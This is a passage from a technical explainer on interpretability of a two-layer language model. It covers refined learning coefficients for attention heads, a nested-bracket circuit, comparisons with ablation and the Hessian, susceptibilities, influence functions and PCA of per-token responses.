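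In the second layer, K-means with two clusters separates the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, and three other clustering algorithms produce the same split. With four clusters, the multigram heads split into three pairs. One pair is the bracket heads, 1:3 and 1:5. The other two are 1:0 with 1:4 and 1:1 with 1:2, and nothing obvious in the ablation examples corresponds to the split between them.

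The clusters match the head types less cleanly in the first layer. With two clusters, the multigram head 0:0 is grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either 0:0 or the current-token head separates from that group, depending on the algorithm. At step 8,500, 0:0 spread its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text, and it became an ordinary multigram head only later. This may explain its odd position, because its curve covers the whole of training while its type describes only the finished network.

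With eight curves per layer, this kind of agreement can happen by chance. Two second-layer heads picked at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of being the two induction heads. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of clusters by eye, because standard clustering scores worked poorly with so few curves.

The results from three more training runs, each with a different random seed, are more reassuring. The researchers assigned the heads from these runs to clusters fitted on the original run, and most were assigned to the cluster for their own type. In one run, a previous-token head was assigned to the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out from the rest. Two of the four runs have two induction heads and two previous-token heads, while the other two have one of each.

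### What the final height means

In the second layer, heads whose coefficients are higher at the end of training tend to have memorized more multigrams, while heads with lower final values tend to follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching. This fits the interpretation of the coefficient as a number of bits, since a long list of phrases takes more information to specify than a short rule. Jesse Hoogland, who worked on both studies, said in *38.2*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024), that others had seen a similar link with memorization in small networks trained on artificial tasks.

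The count behind this result is fairly crude. For each head, Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 predictions that worsened most when the head was ablated and counted the distinct patterns among them. The count therefore measures how varied those predictions are, and it can't exceed 1,000 even if the head has stored more phrases. The second layer also has only six multigram heads. A low coefficient doesn't guarantee a simple rule either, as the lookup-table example from Lau and colleagues showed.

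Wang and colleagues say that they could not have clustered the heads by type confidently without seeing how the values changed over training. One reason is that induction heads and bracket heads both end with low values, so a low final value suggests that a head follows some simple rule but doesn't indicate which one. The method therefore requires checkpoints from throughout training, and many released models come with only the final weights.

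### Two induction heads on computer code

Changing the data had little effect when all the weights could vary. Wang and colleagues estimated the whole network's coefficient on simple stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and texts in several human languages, and the results looked much like the original curve shifted up or down. The values for abstracts decreased in the order mathematics, computer science, physics and economics, but the stages remained recognisable in all of them. Only programming code gave a clearly different curve, in which the development of induction stands out.

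Measuring the coefficients on code made more of a difference for single heads. The induction heads had higher coefficients on code than on the training data, while heads that store phrases rarely found in code had lower ones. Wang and colleagues had predicted both results.

The estimates on code also separated the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. Their coefficients end up nearly identical on the training data, but on code 1:6 ends well above 1:7. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the predictions that worsened most. As predicted, the examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7.

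This check mattered because the sampler's drift toward better weights can also lower an estimate on new data. Head 1:7's lower value might have meant only that training had left the head further from its best weights for code. The ablation examples make specialisation the more likely explanation, although Wang and colleagues present them as a selection and don't count how many of the predictions involve syntax.

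The curves on code also suggest that 1:7 formed before 1:6, because the curve for 1:7 bends and peaks several thousand steps earlier. To test this, Wang and colleagues used the in-context learning score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which had fallen during LM4 as the induction heads formed. When they ablated 1:7, so that any drop in the score should come mainly from 1:6, the drop coincided with the peak in the coefficient of 1:6. When they ablated 1:6 instead, the drop coincided with the peak for 1:7. When they computed a single coefficient by letting the weights of both heads vary together, its peak matched the end of the drop in the intact network.

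This is probably the study's best evidence that a refined coefficient can locate a change. On one kind of data, the coefficient singled out two heads of the same type and showed a separate point in training at which each changed. An experiment that doesn't use the coefficient gave matching times. These results don't establish that the code in the training set caused head 1:6 to develop as it did. Wang and colleagues say only that code may have influenced it significantly.

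### Tracing a circuit for nested brackets

The induction circuit was already well known, so finding its heads again mainly tested the method. Wang and colleagues also used the refined coefficients to search for a new circuit in which multigram heads in the two layers work together.

A single attention head can predict a skip-trigram, a three-token pattern in which the first token can come any distance before the other two. Some patterns seem to need more than one head. For example, if a text opens a parenthesis and then a quotation mark, the quotation mark has to close first, so the right closing token depends on the order in which the two opened.

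Wang and colleagues chose which stage to examine by comparing the network with shallower ones. The two-layer network behaves much like a one-layer transformer during LM2, and the two begin to differ around LM3, so if heads in different layers start to coordinate, LM3 is a natural time for it. They guessed that this coordination would displace some of the simpler multigrams that the heads had already stored.

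This refined coefficient uses a one-layer transformer as the substitute for the training data, so a fall in a head's coefficient suggests that the head holds less information about simple multigrams. Early in training, the coefficient curves resemble those for the ordinary data, but around LM3 they begin to lag behind them in all heads. During that stage, the coefficient starts to decrease for the multigram heads in the first layer while still increasing for heads in the second. The second-layer coefficients start to decrease only in LM5, and less steeply.

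The previous-token, current-token and induction heads are among those with the largest relative decrease because they all help with simple multigrams at step 8,500 but have other roles by the end. The first-layer multigram heads are also in this group, which was surprising because ablation had indicated that they were mainly involved in multigrams throughout training.

A relative decrease across all heads would be likely even if none of them had forgotten a phrase. Once the two-layer network predicts better than the one-layer model, their predictions no longer match. The sampler can then lower the loss measured against the one-layer model's predictions by moving back toward them, which reduces the estimate. The difference in timing between the layers is harder to explain this way, but the explanation is still consistent with the estimates because some heads may be able to move back further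 than others. The coefficient therefore suggested what to investigate, and the rest of the work used other tools.

Wang and colleagues repeated their ablations at step 8,500 and compared the results with those at the end of training to see whether the heads had changed roles. At the earlier step, ablating head 0:7 made the model worse at completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, these completions were no longer among the predictions most affected by ablating 0:7, and ablating it damaged many of the same bracket patterns as ablating head 1:5.

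The work of predicting some other phrases also moved from the first layer to the second. Early on, 0:0 helped to predict "ago" after a span of time, as in "years ago", and 1:0 apparently wasn't involved. By the end, 1:0 did this instead, and 0:0 helped with "ago" only where it finishes a word, as in "Santiago". Predicting the second half of comparisons such as "more … than" similarly moved from 0:7 to 1:1. These individual examples support the idea that the first layer stopped predicting some simple multigrams, but Wang and colleagues don't estimate what share of all multigrams moved.

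Two heads can affect the same predictions without exchanging any information, so Wang and colleagues next used path patching to test whether head 1:5 uses the output of the first-layer multigram heads. They ran the network on artificial sentences containing parentheses, with the multigram heads ablated, and saved the output of 1:5. Then they ran the intact network on the same sentences, replacing only the output of 1:5 with the saved one. Any increase in loss must come from removing what the multigram heads pass to 1:5, since their other effects are unchanged.

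Patching increased the loss on nested brackets, starting around when the researchers expected the first-layer heads to change roles. On brackets that aren't nested, patching increased the loss somewhat during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5. In the finished network, head 1:5 can apparently close a simple bracket without the first-layer multigram heads but relies on them when brackets are nested.

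**Whether the weights fit together.** The last piece of evidence is the K-composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced for transformer circuits. It measures how far a later head, in deciding where to attend, uses the part of the residual stream that an earlier head writes to:

K-composition = ‖M · W‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, M is the matrix the later head uses to score earlier positions for attention, and ‖ · ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per position and the earlier head wrote only to the first. The score would be 1 if the later head used only the first number and 0 if it used only the second.

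The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and began to rise during LM4, while the scores between multigram heads and induction heads began to fall during LM4. For each first-layer multigram head, the scores with the different second-layer multigram heads rose together. The scores are calculated from the weights alone, so they show that the later heads could readily use the earlier heads' output, not that they do. Path patching shows that at least head 1:5 does use it.

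These results are good evidence that the heads coordinate. Wang and colleagues believe this is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. It is less clear how the circuit works. Researchers have described procedures a transformer could use to match nested brackets of any number of kinds, but Wang and colleagues did not check whether these heads use one. They also don't know what the current-token head contributes, although its K-composition with the second-layer multigram heads rises steeply toward the end of LM4 and falls again early in LM5. Hoogland told Filan that they still did not fully understand the model, and described the shift of information between layers as an observation that can prompt an investigation.

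The additional training runs support the first part of this account. In some of them, the whole network's coefficient never decreases, so there is no stage LM3, but the coefficients of the multigram heads always begin to fall after LM2. A change in a few heads can therefore be visible in their separate curves but not in the total. Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, had found LM3 in all five of their earlier runs. Wang and colleagues report curves and clusters for the additional runs but no path patching, so the evidence for the circuit comes from one trained network.

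### Would a simpler measurement have done as well?

Coefficient estimates are slow and need careful tuning, so it matters whether simpler measurements would have identified the same heads. Wang and colleagues compared the coefficient with ablation and with measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

The Hessian's trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it measures the total curvature of the loss. The full matrix for this network would have about 11 trillion entries, but there is a way to estimate the trace without writing it out:

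trace(H) = E[vᵀHv]

where each entry of the vector v is +1 or −1 at random. For a matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entries b, the product is either a + c + 2b or a + c − 2b, and the average is a + c. Wang and colleagues used 100 data samples and 50 random vectors, at a cost similar to that of the coefficient. The trace is easier to tune, since changing these two numbers affected little except the noise.

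For the whole network, the trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. It also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC mostly levelled off. For single heads it did moderately well. The current-token head stood out by the size of its trace, and the traces of the first-layer multigram heads peaked together around the end of LM2 or LM3. In the second layer, though, the curve for the induction head 1:6 could be mistaken for that of a multigram head. It has two peaks, but the curves are unstable enough that either might be noise. On code, the traces were so noisy that Wang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They suspect a problem with the method, since some earlier runs with less computation had been less noisy.

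They tried two related measures on the whole network only. The trace of the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how fast predictions change as the weights move, followed the Hessian trace but was noisier. The Hessian's rank, the number of directions with nonzero curvature, is more closely connected to theory because half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. To estimate the rank, they had to choose a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero. Neither a fixed threshold of 500 nor one set at 7% of the largest curvature recovered the stages.

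The coefficient gave clearer curves than the Hessian trace, but the rank estimates used only three data samples and one random vector, and Wang and colleagues doubt that they measured the rank accurately. These results support a weaker claim than the one they make in the introduction to their appendix, that the coefficient consistently outperforms all these measures.

Ablation is the stronger competing method, and it generally takes less compute because it needs only forward passes through the network and no gradients. Wang and colleagues tracked how much the loss rose when they replaced each head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on a different text. The last method, called resampling ablation, separated the types of head best. With all three methods, the previous-token heads were identifiable by a rise during LM4, and the induction head 1:7 was easy to see.

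Neither the refined coefficient nor ablation was better for every head. The coefficient made 1:6 and the current-token head more distinct. Ablation showed more clearly that 0:0 had an unusual early role, while the coefficient showed more clearly that it would end up as a multigram head. At the end of training, resampling ablation ranked the heads in almost the same order as the coefficient, and the Hessian trace gave a similar order. Ablation would have been the sensible choice if the only goal were to rank heads in the finished network. Hoogland also conceded to Filan that a number of other techniques could probably produce the clusters.

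The coefficient's clearest contributions both combine weight and data refinement. It separated 1:6 from 1:7 on code, and it drew attention to the first-layer multigram heads. The comparison with ablation is incomplete even for these results. Wang and colleagues tracked ablation scores over training but did not break them down by kind of data. Ablating 1:6 and 1:7 on GitHub code at each checkpoint would have taken little compute and might have shown the same separation. The case for the coefficient is somewhat stronger for the first-layer heads. Ablation examples from step 8,500 and from the end of training were enough to show that 0:7 had changed roles, but the coefficient gave Wang and colleagues a reason to compare them.

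## How does a susceptibility measure a component's response to a change in the data?

A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if the training data shifted slightly toward another kind of data. Researchers can estimate it from samples drawn on the original data alone, which largely avoids two problems Wang and colleagues faced. They needed a separate sampling run for every pairing of a head with a dataset, and on new data the sampler could drift toward better weights. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined susceptibilities for neural networks in *Structural Inference* and estimated them in the same two-layer transformer.

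### Predicting a response from fluctuations

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the change in its magnetisation per unit of a weak applied field. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates the idea with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with a gap one site wide runs down the middle of the grid, and one spin in the left half serves as a probe.

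They recorded how the probe fluctuated together with the total spin of each half, without applying a field to the probe. The covariance of two quantities, Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is positive if they tend to be high at the same time. At intermediate temperatures, the probe's covariance with the left half reached at least 25 times its covariance with the right half. A weak field on the probe would change each half's total spin in proportion to its covariance with the probe, so the fluctuations are enough to show which side of the wall the probe is on. The ratio fell toward 1 near the temperature at which the whole grid starts to align, so the wall was visible only at some temperatures.

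In a neural network, the weights take the place of the spins, the loss takes the place of the energy, and a change in the data takes the place of the field. Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, such as computer code. Mixing in a share h of the probe data gives

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

The loss is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions:

L_h = (1 − h)L + hL′

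As h grows from zero, L_h changes at the rate L′ − L, which we can call ΔL. Each h has its own local posterior, with a density proportional to exp(−nβ · L_h(w)) · g(w), where g(w) = exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²) is the pull toward the checkpoint. Now choose an observable φ, meaning any function of the weights, and write E_h[φ] for its average over that posterior. Its susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · dE_h[φ]/dh at h = 0

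To calculate the derivative, write the average as a fraction, E_h[φ] = A(h)/Z(h), with

A(h) = ∫ φ(w) · exp(−nβ · L_h(w)) · g(w) dw

Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβ · L_h(w)) · g(w) dw

Differentiating either integral with respect to h multiplies its integrand by −nβ · ΔL. Dividing by Z turns the integrals back into averages, so at h = 0

A′/Z = −nβ · E[φ · ΔL]

Z′/Z = −nβ · E[ΔL]

where E is the average over the unshifted posterior. By the quotient rule, the derivative of A/Z is A′/Z − (A/Z) · (Z′/Z), which is −nβ · (E[φ · ΔL] − E[φ] · E[ΔL]). The bracket is a covariance, and dividing by nβ leaves

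χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Computing the right-hand side doesn't require sampling on the shifted data. Adding probe data makes weights that do relatively badly on it less likely, so if φ tends to be high at those weights, the average of φ falls.

We can check this with only two possible weight settings, A and B, that are equally likely. Suppose φ is 0 at A and 1 at B, and ΔL is 0 at A and 0.2 at B. The covariance is 0.1 − 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05, so χ is −0.05. To calculate the response directly, take nβ = 10 and h = 0.1. The shift multiplies the relative weight of B by exp(−0.2), or 0.82, so the probability of B drops from 0.5 to 0.45. The average of φ changes by −0.05, and dividing by h and by nβ gives −0.05 again.

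Physicists call this result the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet trace the same identity in Bayesian statistics to Paul Gustafson's 1996 work.

### The loss as one component varies

To study a component, Baker and colleagues use as their observable the rise in the training loss when only that component's weights move. With the weights split as before into the component's own weights v and all the others u, it is

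φ(w) = δ(u − u*) · [L(w) − L(w*)]

The Dirac delta δ is an infinitely narrow spike that keeps only the sets of weights with u at its checkpoint value. This choice relates the susceptibility to the weight-refined LLC, whose estimate is nβ times the average of the same loss difference over the component's weights.

The simplest example has a single weight, so there is nothing to freeze. Let the training loss be ½aw² and the probe loss ½b(w − c)², and set γ = 0. The local posterior is then a bell curve centred at 0 with variance 1/(nβa). The observable is ½aw², and the difference between the losses is

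ΔL = ½(b − a)w² − bcw + ½bc²

The constant ½bc² has no covariance with anything. The part −bcw has none with w², because the bell curve is symmetric and positive and negative values of w cancel. That leaves the w² part. The variance of w² is 2/(nβa)², so

Cov(φ, ΔL) = ½a · ½(b − a) · 2/(nβa)² = (b − a)/(2a(nβ)²)

and therefore

(nβ)²χ = −(b − a)/(2a)

For a = 2 and b = 6, the result is −1. The probe data makes the valley steeper, so the weight has less room to move and its average training loss falls.

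The result does not depend on the shift c, so this observable shows that the new data constrains the weight more tightly, but not which way the data would move it. If the observable were the weight itself, the susceptibility would be χ = bc/(nβa), which depends on the direction.

The reason is that the training loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from it raises the loss very little. The increase grows with the square of the move, though, and can soon dominate. With c = 1 and nβ = 30, the derivative predicts that a 10% share of probe data lowers the average of φ from 0.017 to 0.013. The average instead rises to 0.076, because the weight has moved a quarter of the way to the new minimum. In this example, the average falls only while the share of probe data stays below about 0.4%. A susceptibility may therefore give the wrong sign for a shift that would seem modest to someone choosing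 training data.

Losses of real networks aren't exactly quadratic, and then direction can matter. Elliott and Murfet derive a general formula for losses with a single, nondegenerate minimum. For one weight it becomes, to leading order,

(nβ)²χ = −(b − a)/(2a) + sT/(2a²)

where s is the slope of the probe loss at the checkpoint, b is its second derivative there, and T is the third derivative of the training loss. If T isn't zero, the valley is lopsided and the samples lie slightly to its gentler side on average. Pushing them further that way raises their average loss, and pushing them back lowers it.

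Elliott and Murfet conclude that the structured responses Baker and colleagues found are direct evidence of such lopsidedness. That conclusion seems too strong. They set aside the steepness part because it averages to zero over the training data, but it can still differ between kinds of data. In the example above, T is zero but the response is −1.

The sampler's settings also affect the susceptibility, more than they affect the LLC. With a pull of strength γ toward the checkpoint, the variance of w becomes 1/(nβa + γ), and the susceptibility depends on the square of this variance. At the values Baker and colleagues used, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the response in the example shrinks from −1 to about −0.03.

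### Is it the rate of change of the refined coefficient?

Baker and colleagues suggest thinking of this susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC as the data shift. The two are related, but they aren't equal. When the data change, an estimate of the LLC changes for two reasons: the sampler visits different weights, and the loss that it averages is a different function. The susceptibility captures only the change in the weights visited, since its observable is always the training loss. If all averages use the same posterior, the full relation is

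rate of change of the estimated LLC = (nβ)² · χ + nβ · E[ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*)]

In the quadratic example with a = 2 and b = 6, the two parts are −1 and +1, which cancel because a quadratic valley has an LLC of 1/2 however steep it is. The susceptibility can therefore be nonzero even when the LLC isn't changing. In their appendix, Baker and colleagues derive the connection by letting the loss inside the observable change along with the data, which adds the part missing from the susceptibility.

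The connection to the exact coefficient is weaker still. As shown earlier, changing only the proportions of the contexts can't change the exact coefficient for preserving a network's predictions. A susceptibility can still respond to such a change, because it depends on how strongly the data constrain the component's weights.

The definition also works at other values of h. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the observable is the loss on some dataset, and the response can be measured at a mixture other than the training distribution. The sampler must then run on that mixture, as it does for a data-refined LLC, so the method no longer saves computation.

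### From datasets to single tokens

The probe distribution can be as narrow as one prediction. If it always produces the context x followed by the token y, its loss is ℓ(w) = −log p(y | x, w), and the susceptibility is

χ(x, y) = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The per-token susceptibility is a component's response to giving one token in one context slightly more weight. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the construction beyond text prediction to models that score answers, where a single data point is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer.

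The susceptibility to any probe distribution q′ is the average of the per-token values χ(x, y) over the tokens that q′ produces, because the loss on q′ is an average of per-token losses and covariance is linear. The average is zero for the training distribution, since shifting the data toward that distribution leaves them unchanged. This averaging also makes the relation between data and response useful in reverse, for choosing data that should produce a desired change, as in *Patterning* (2026).

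A small response to a dataset can therefore hide large responses to its tokens. On about 163,000 tokens of web text from Common Crawl, Baker and colleagues found that the positive values for head 0:0 added up to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095, for a total of −2,069. A small total is expected because web text makes up a large part of the Pile.

### Two sets of samples

The Dirac delta complicates the estimate, because a sampler that moves all the weights will never land exactly on u = u*. Baker and colleagues solve this with two kinds of sampling run, both on the training data:

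1. Run SGLD with every weight outside the component frozen. At each sample, record the training loss L and the loss ℓ on each token of interest.
2. Run SGLD again with all the weights free to move, and record the same losses. One such run can serve every component.
3. Combine the two, writing E_C for averages over the component's samples and E_all for averages over the samples from the whole network:

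χ = −E_C[(L − L(w*)) · (ℓ − L)] + E_C[L − L(w*)] · E_all[ℓ − L]

This has the form of a covariance, except that one average uses a different set of samples. The delta appears wherever the observable does, so the averages that include it are taken with frozen weights. The average of ℓ − L alone comes from differentiating Z, the normalising constant for the whole network, so it is taken with all the weights varying.

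The formula leaves out a factor, the density that the full posterior assigns to the slice u = u*. Nobody computes this factor, and it differs between components, so the raw values for two heads aren't on the same scale. Elliott and Murfet show that standardizing each component's values, by subtracting their mean over all tokens and dividing by their standard deviation, removes the factor. This leaves only the pattern across tokens, so it also removes any real difference in the overall strength of two heads' responses. Sizes are also hard to compare across datasets, because a dataset very unlike the training data tends to produce larger values simply because of that difference.

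A small example shows what the mixed averages do. Suppose a network has two weights, v in the component and u outside it, both at 0, and makes three kinds of prediction. With γ = 0, the formula gives these susceptibilities for the component:

| Kind of token | Share of the data | Loss, up to a constant | (nβ)²χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on v | 1/4 | 2v² | −1.75 |
| Depends on u | 1/4 | 2u² | +1.25 |
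| Depends on neither | 1/2 | 0 | +0.25 |

The training loss is ½v² + ½u², and the susceptibilities average to zero over the data, as they must. But the component has a clear positive response to tokens that depend only on u, although its own weight does not affect them. Upweighting those tokens holds u closer to its checkpoint value, which increases the full posterior's density on the slice u = u* and so raises the average of the observable.

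The average E_all[ℓ − L] is also the same for every component. Each head's estimate contains a multiple of it, so some of the similarity between the heads' responses comes from the whole network's sensitivity to a token. Elliott and Murfet describe a later version of the standardization that also subtracts each token's mean over all components, which should remove much of this shared part.

Baker and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps with batches of 64 texts for whole datasets, and used 100 steps with batches of 16 for single tokens. They sampled with plain SGLD, which Hitchcock and Hoogland had found less stable than RMSPropSGLD. They also replaced pure probe data with a mixture of 90% training data and 10% probe data. Since the covariance is linear in ΔL, this only divides the result by ten. The average of the per-token values should therefore be ten times the value for the dataset,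 which gave them a useful check. Across all heads and datasets, the best-fitting line had a slope of 9.79 and the correlation was 0.96. This is good evidence that the two calculations are consistent, although both depend on the same sampler.

The amount of computation grows with the number of components, since each needs its own sampling run. An extra dataset adds only forward passes. Measuring every head on every dataset at 29 checkpoints took ten A100 graphics processors about 20 hours each. Baker and colleagues also ran the method on all 384 heads in each of two larger language models, which cost about $2,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

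The estimate also differs from the definition because the sampler uses the loss on a finite dataset instead of the average loss over the true data distribution. Elliott and Murfet report a proof that this difference vanishes as nβ grows and β shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't cover errors made by the sampler. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation and say that the effect of SGLD's settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood.

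### What a negative or positive value means

Standardization subtracts the part of a per-token susceptibility that is the same for all tokens, leaving −Cov(φ, ℓ) relative to the average token, apart from the scale. Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of the result as follows.

If the value is negative, changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on this token. The component is then said to *express* the token, meaning it helps predict y after x. A bracket head should behave like this on closing brackets, because disturbing its weights raises both the loss on those brackets and the overall loss.

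If the value is positive, changes that raise the overall loss tend to make this token more probable. Baker and colleagues say that the component *suppresses* the token. This is plausible because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so a head that favours one continuation must make others less probable. They also cite earlier studies that found components whose function seems to be suppression, including a head that inhibits copying in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

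These readings are reasonable guesses about a mechanism, but the definition doesn't imply them. In the two-weight example, the component has a positive susceptibility to the tokens that depend on u, even though it neither promotes nor opposes them. A positive value can therefore mean that some other part of the network handles the token. The negative value for tokens that depend on v fits the expression reading, which seems better supported than the suppression reading, at least in this example.

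Baker and colleagues compared the per-token susceptibilities of heads 0:0 and 1:2 with the change in loss when they ablated each head by replacing its output with zero. The two measures were almost uncorrelated on code and mathematics problems. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities carry information that ablation does not. But it also means that a token's negative susceptibility is a poor guide to whether removing the head would damage the prediction of that token. Removing a head is a much larger change than slightly perturbing its weights, which may explain some of the disagreement.

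Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with effects on logits, the scores that a transformer gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Earlier researchers had classified a neuron as a prediction neuron if it directly and strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and as a suppression neuron if it lowers them. If the sign of a susceptibility marked the same distinction, a head with negative susceptibilities to a token should usually contain neurons that raise that token's logit. For each head and token, they plotted the average susceptibility against the average direct effect of the head's neurons on the token's logit. The fitted lines were nearly flat, sloped upward for some heads and downward for others, and explained very little of the variation. Baker and colleagues conclude that there is no simple relation between susceptibilities and these direct effects.

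This negative result has two limits. Averaging over contexts hides cases where a head promotes a token in one context and opposes it in another. Direct effects also exclude what a first-layer head does through the second layer, which is most of the known role of a previous-token head. So the result is evidence against equating the two notions of suppression, but a head could still oppose a token indirectly.

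### Influence functions

A related method leaves components out and asks how training on one example affects the prediction of another. Statisticians call this an influence function. The classical version estimates how far the best weights move when one training example gets a little more weight:

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, ∇φ is the gradient of the quantity of interest, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. For a single weight with curvature a, the formula is the product of the two slopes divided by −a. If the weight has no effect on the training loss, a is zero and the formula divides by zero. Neural networks have many directions in weight space that don't affect the training loss.

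Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the formula with a covariance over the local posterior. The influence of example i on example j is

−Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

which stays finite in flat directions because γ limits how far the samples can spread. It is a susceptibility with the loss on a single example as its observable, apart from one detail. Kreer and colleagues add weight to example i without taking any from the rest of the data, so they don't subtract L.

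The loss on a single example usually has a slope at the checkpoint, even though the training loss as a whole doesn't. Elliott and Murfet show that when H is invertible, the susceptibility of an observable with a slope is, to leading order, the classical influence divided by nβ, so it depends on the direction in which the new data would push the weights. The component observable has no slope at a minimum, so this leading term is zero and the response is of order 1/(nβ)², as in the quadratic example.

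One set of samples gives the influences between all pairs of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between the losses on words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between the losses on "3" and "three". They also report that their method predicts the results of retraining experiments about as well as the best classical approximations. This is some evidence that covariances under the local posterior track how a trained network responds to its data, although these tests concern predictions, not components.

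Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the same covariance, without the minus sign, to measure whether a network treats two inputs alike. If the inputs rely on separate sets of weights whose losses add, the covariance should be zero. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each task. Covariances between the tasks were clustered tightly around zero, and those within a task were much larger. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the network uses separate weights for the two tasks.

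Neither method identifies which part of the network two inputs share. Kreer and colleagues mention that their function can be restricted to a subset of the weights, which would make it specific to a component. All the averages would then come from the same frozen-weight samples, and a token that the component can't affect would get a value of exactly zero. In the two-weight example, this would remove the component's response to the tokens that depend only on u.

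## Which patterns in the data can susceptibilities pick out?

A single susceptibility describes how one component responds to one token. To look for patterns across many susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues arrange them in a response matrix, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each attention head. They then search for kinds of tokens to which some heads respond differently from others, an approach they call structural inference. If it works, one calculation gives both a pattern in the data and the heads that handle it, without anyone having to design a score for the pattern beforehand.

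### Splitting the table into patterns

They used principal component analysis (PCA) to split the table into a sum of simpler tables. Each simpler table gives every token a score and every head a loading, and each entry is the token's score times the head's loading. The first table accounts for as much of the variance as possible, the second for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. These principal components (PC1, PC2 and PC3) are patterns in the table, not components of the network.

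A small invented example has an induction head and a multigram head:

| Token | Induction head | Multigram head |
|---|---|---|
| Continues a repeated sequence | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Ends a word | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Starts a word | −1 | −1 |
| Is a space | −1 | −1 |

PC1 is the average of the two heads, which is 1 for the first two tokens and −1 for the others. It accounts for 98% of the variance but doesn't distinguish the heads. PC2 is half the difference between them, which is −0.2 for the repeated sequence, 0.2 for the word ending and 0 for the rest. It accounts for only 2% of the variance, but it links repeated sequences to one head rather than the other.

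The theory behind this reading starts from a table of the probabilities q(y | x) of every next token y after every context x. Singular value decomposition, the calculation underlying PCA, splits this table into modes, each pairing a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equally common contexts that all end in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first context, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both are equally likely after the third context, one mode covers all three contexts and both continuations equally. The other mode contrasts the first context with the second, and capitalized words with newlines. The third context plays no part in this contrast because it favours neither continuation.

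A shift in the data strengthens some modes and weakens others. Susceptibilities are linear in the shift, so the response of head j to a shift toward dataset d is a sum over modes m:

χ_j(d) = Σ c_m(d) · χ_{m,j}

Here c_m(d) is how much the shift changes mode m, and χ_{m,j} is the head's susceptibility to that mode. For all datasets and heads together, the equation becomes X = CP, where X is the response matrix, C describes only the data, and P describes how the network responds. PCA also splits X into a data part and a network part, so Baker and colleagues read the scores as patterns in the data and the loadings as structures in the network.

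The equation gives a reason to try PCA but doesn't guarantee that PCA finds the modes. Many pairs of matrices have the same product. PCA picks a pair whose patterns are at right angles to one another, but a network's responses to different modes may not be. A table with eight columns has at most eight principal components, while natural text must have far more modes, so each component probably mixes several. The derivation for whole datasets also assumes that the shift changes only what follows each context, whereas a shift from general text to computer code changes the contexts too.

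For single tokens, Gordon and colleagues derive a similar equation and conclude that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar rows. Two tokens should also have similar rows if the network isn't sensitive to the difference between them. They suggest that a group of similar rows usually reflects one dominant mode, but their own example includes an exception. In the evenly split case, a capitalized word after the first context and a newline after the second have equal coefficients on both modes. Only mixed terms, which pair one mode's contexts with the other's continuations, distinguish these two tokens.

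### Three patterns in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied PCA to the two-layer transformer from the earlier studies, near the end of its training. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, standardized each head's column, and analysed the two layers separately. To interpret a principal component, they took the tokens with the largest positive and negative scores and counted how many fitted each of six patterns:

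- **Word start:** a space followed by letters.
- **Word part:** letters that don't complete a word.
- **Word end:** letters followed by a space, a delimiter or a formatting token.
- **Induction pattern:** the second token of a pair that has already occurred in the text, if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general.
- **Spacing:** spaces, newlines, tabs and similar characters.
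- **Right delimiter:** closing brackets and tokens that contain them.

Because the network's vocabulary is small, it often has to build a word from several pieces. "Wavelength", for example, takes three.

| | Variance in the first layer | Variance in the second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Contrast between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word ends, induction patterns and right delimiters against word starts and spacing | None, since all heads have similar loadings |
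| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word ends against induction patterns | The induction circuit against the other heads |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Right delimiters stand out, with differences between the layers | Five heads, including the bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, against the rest |

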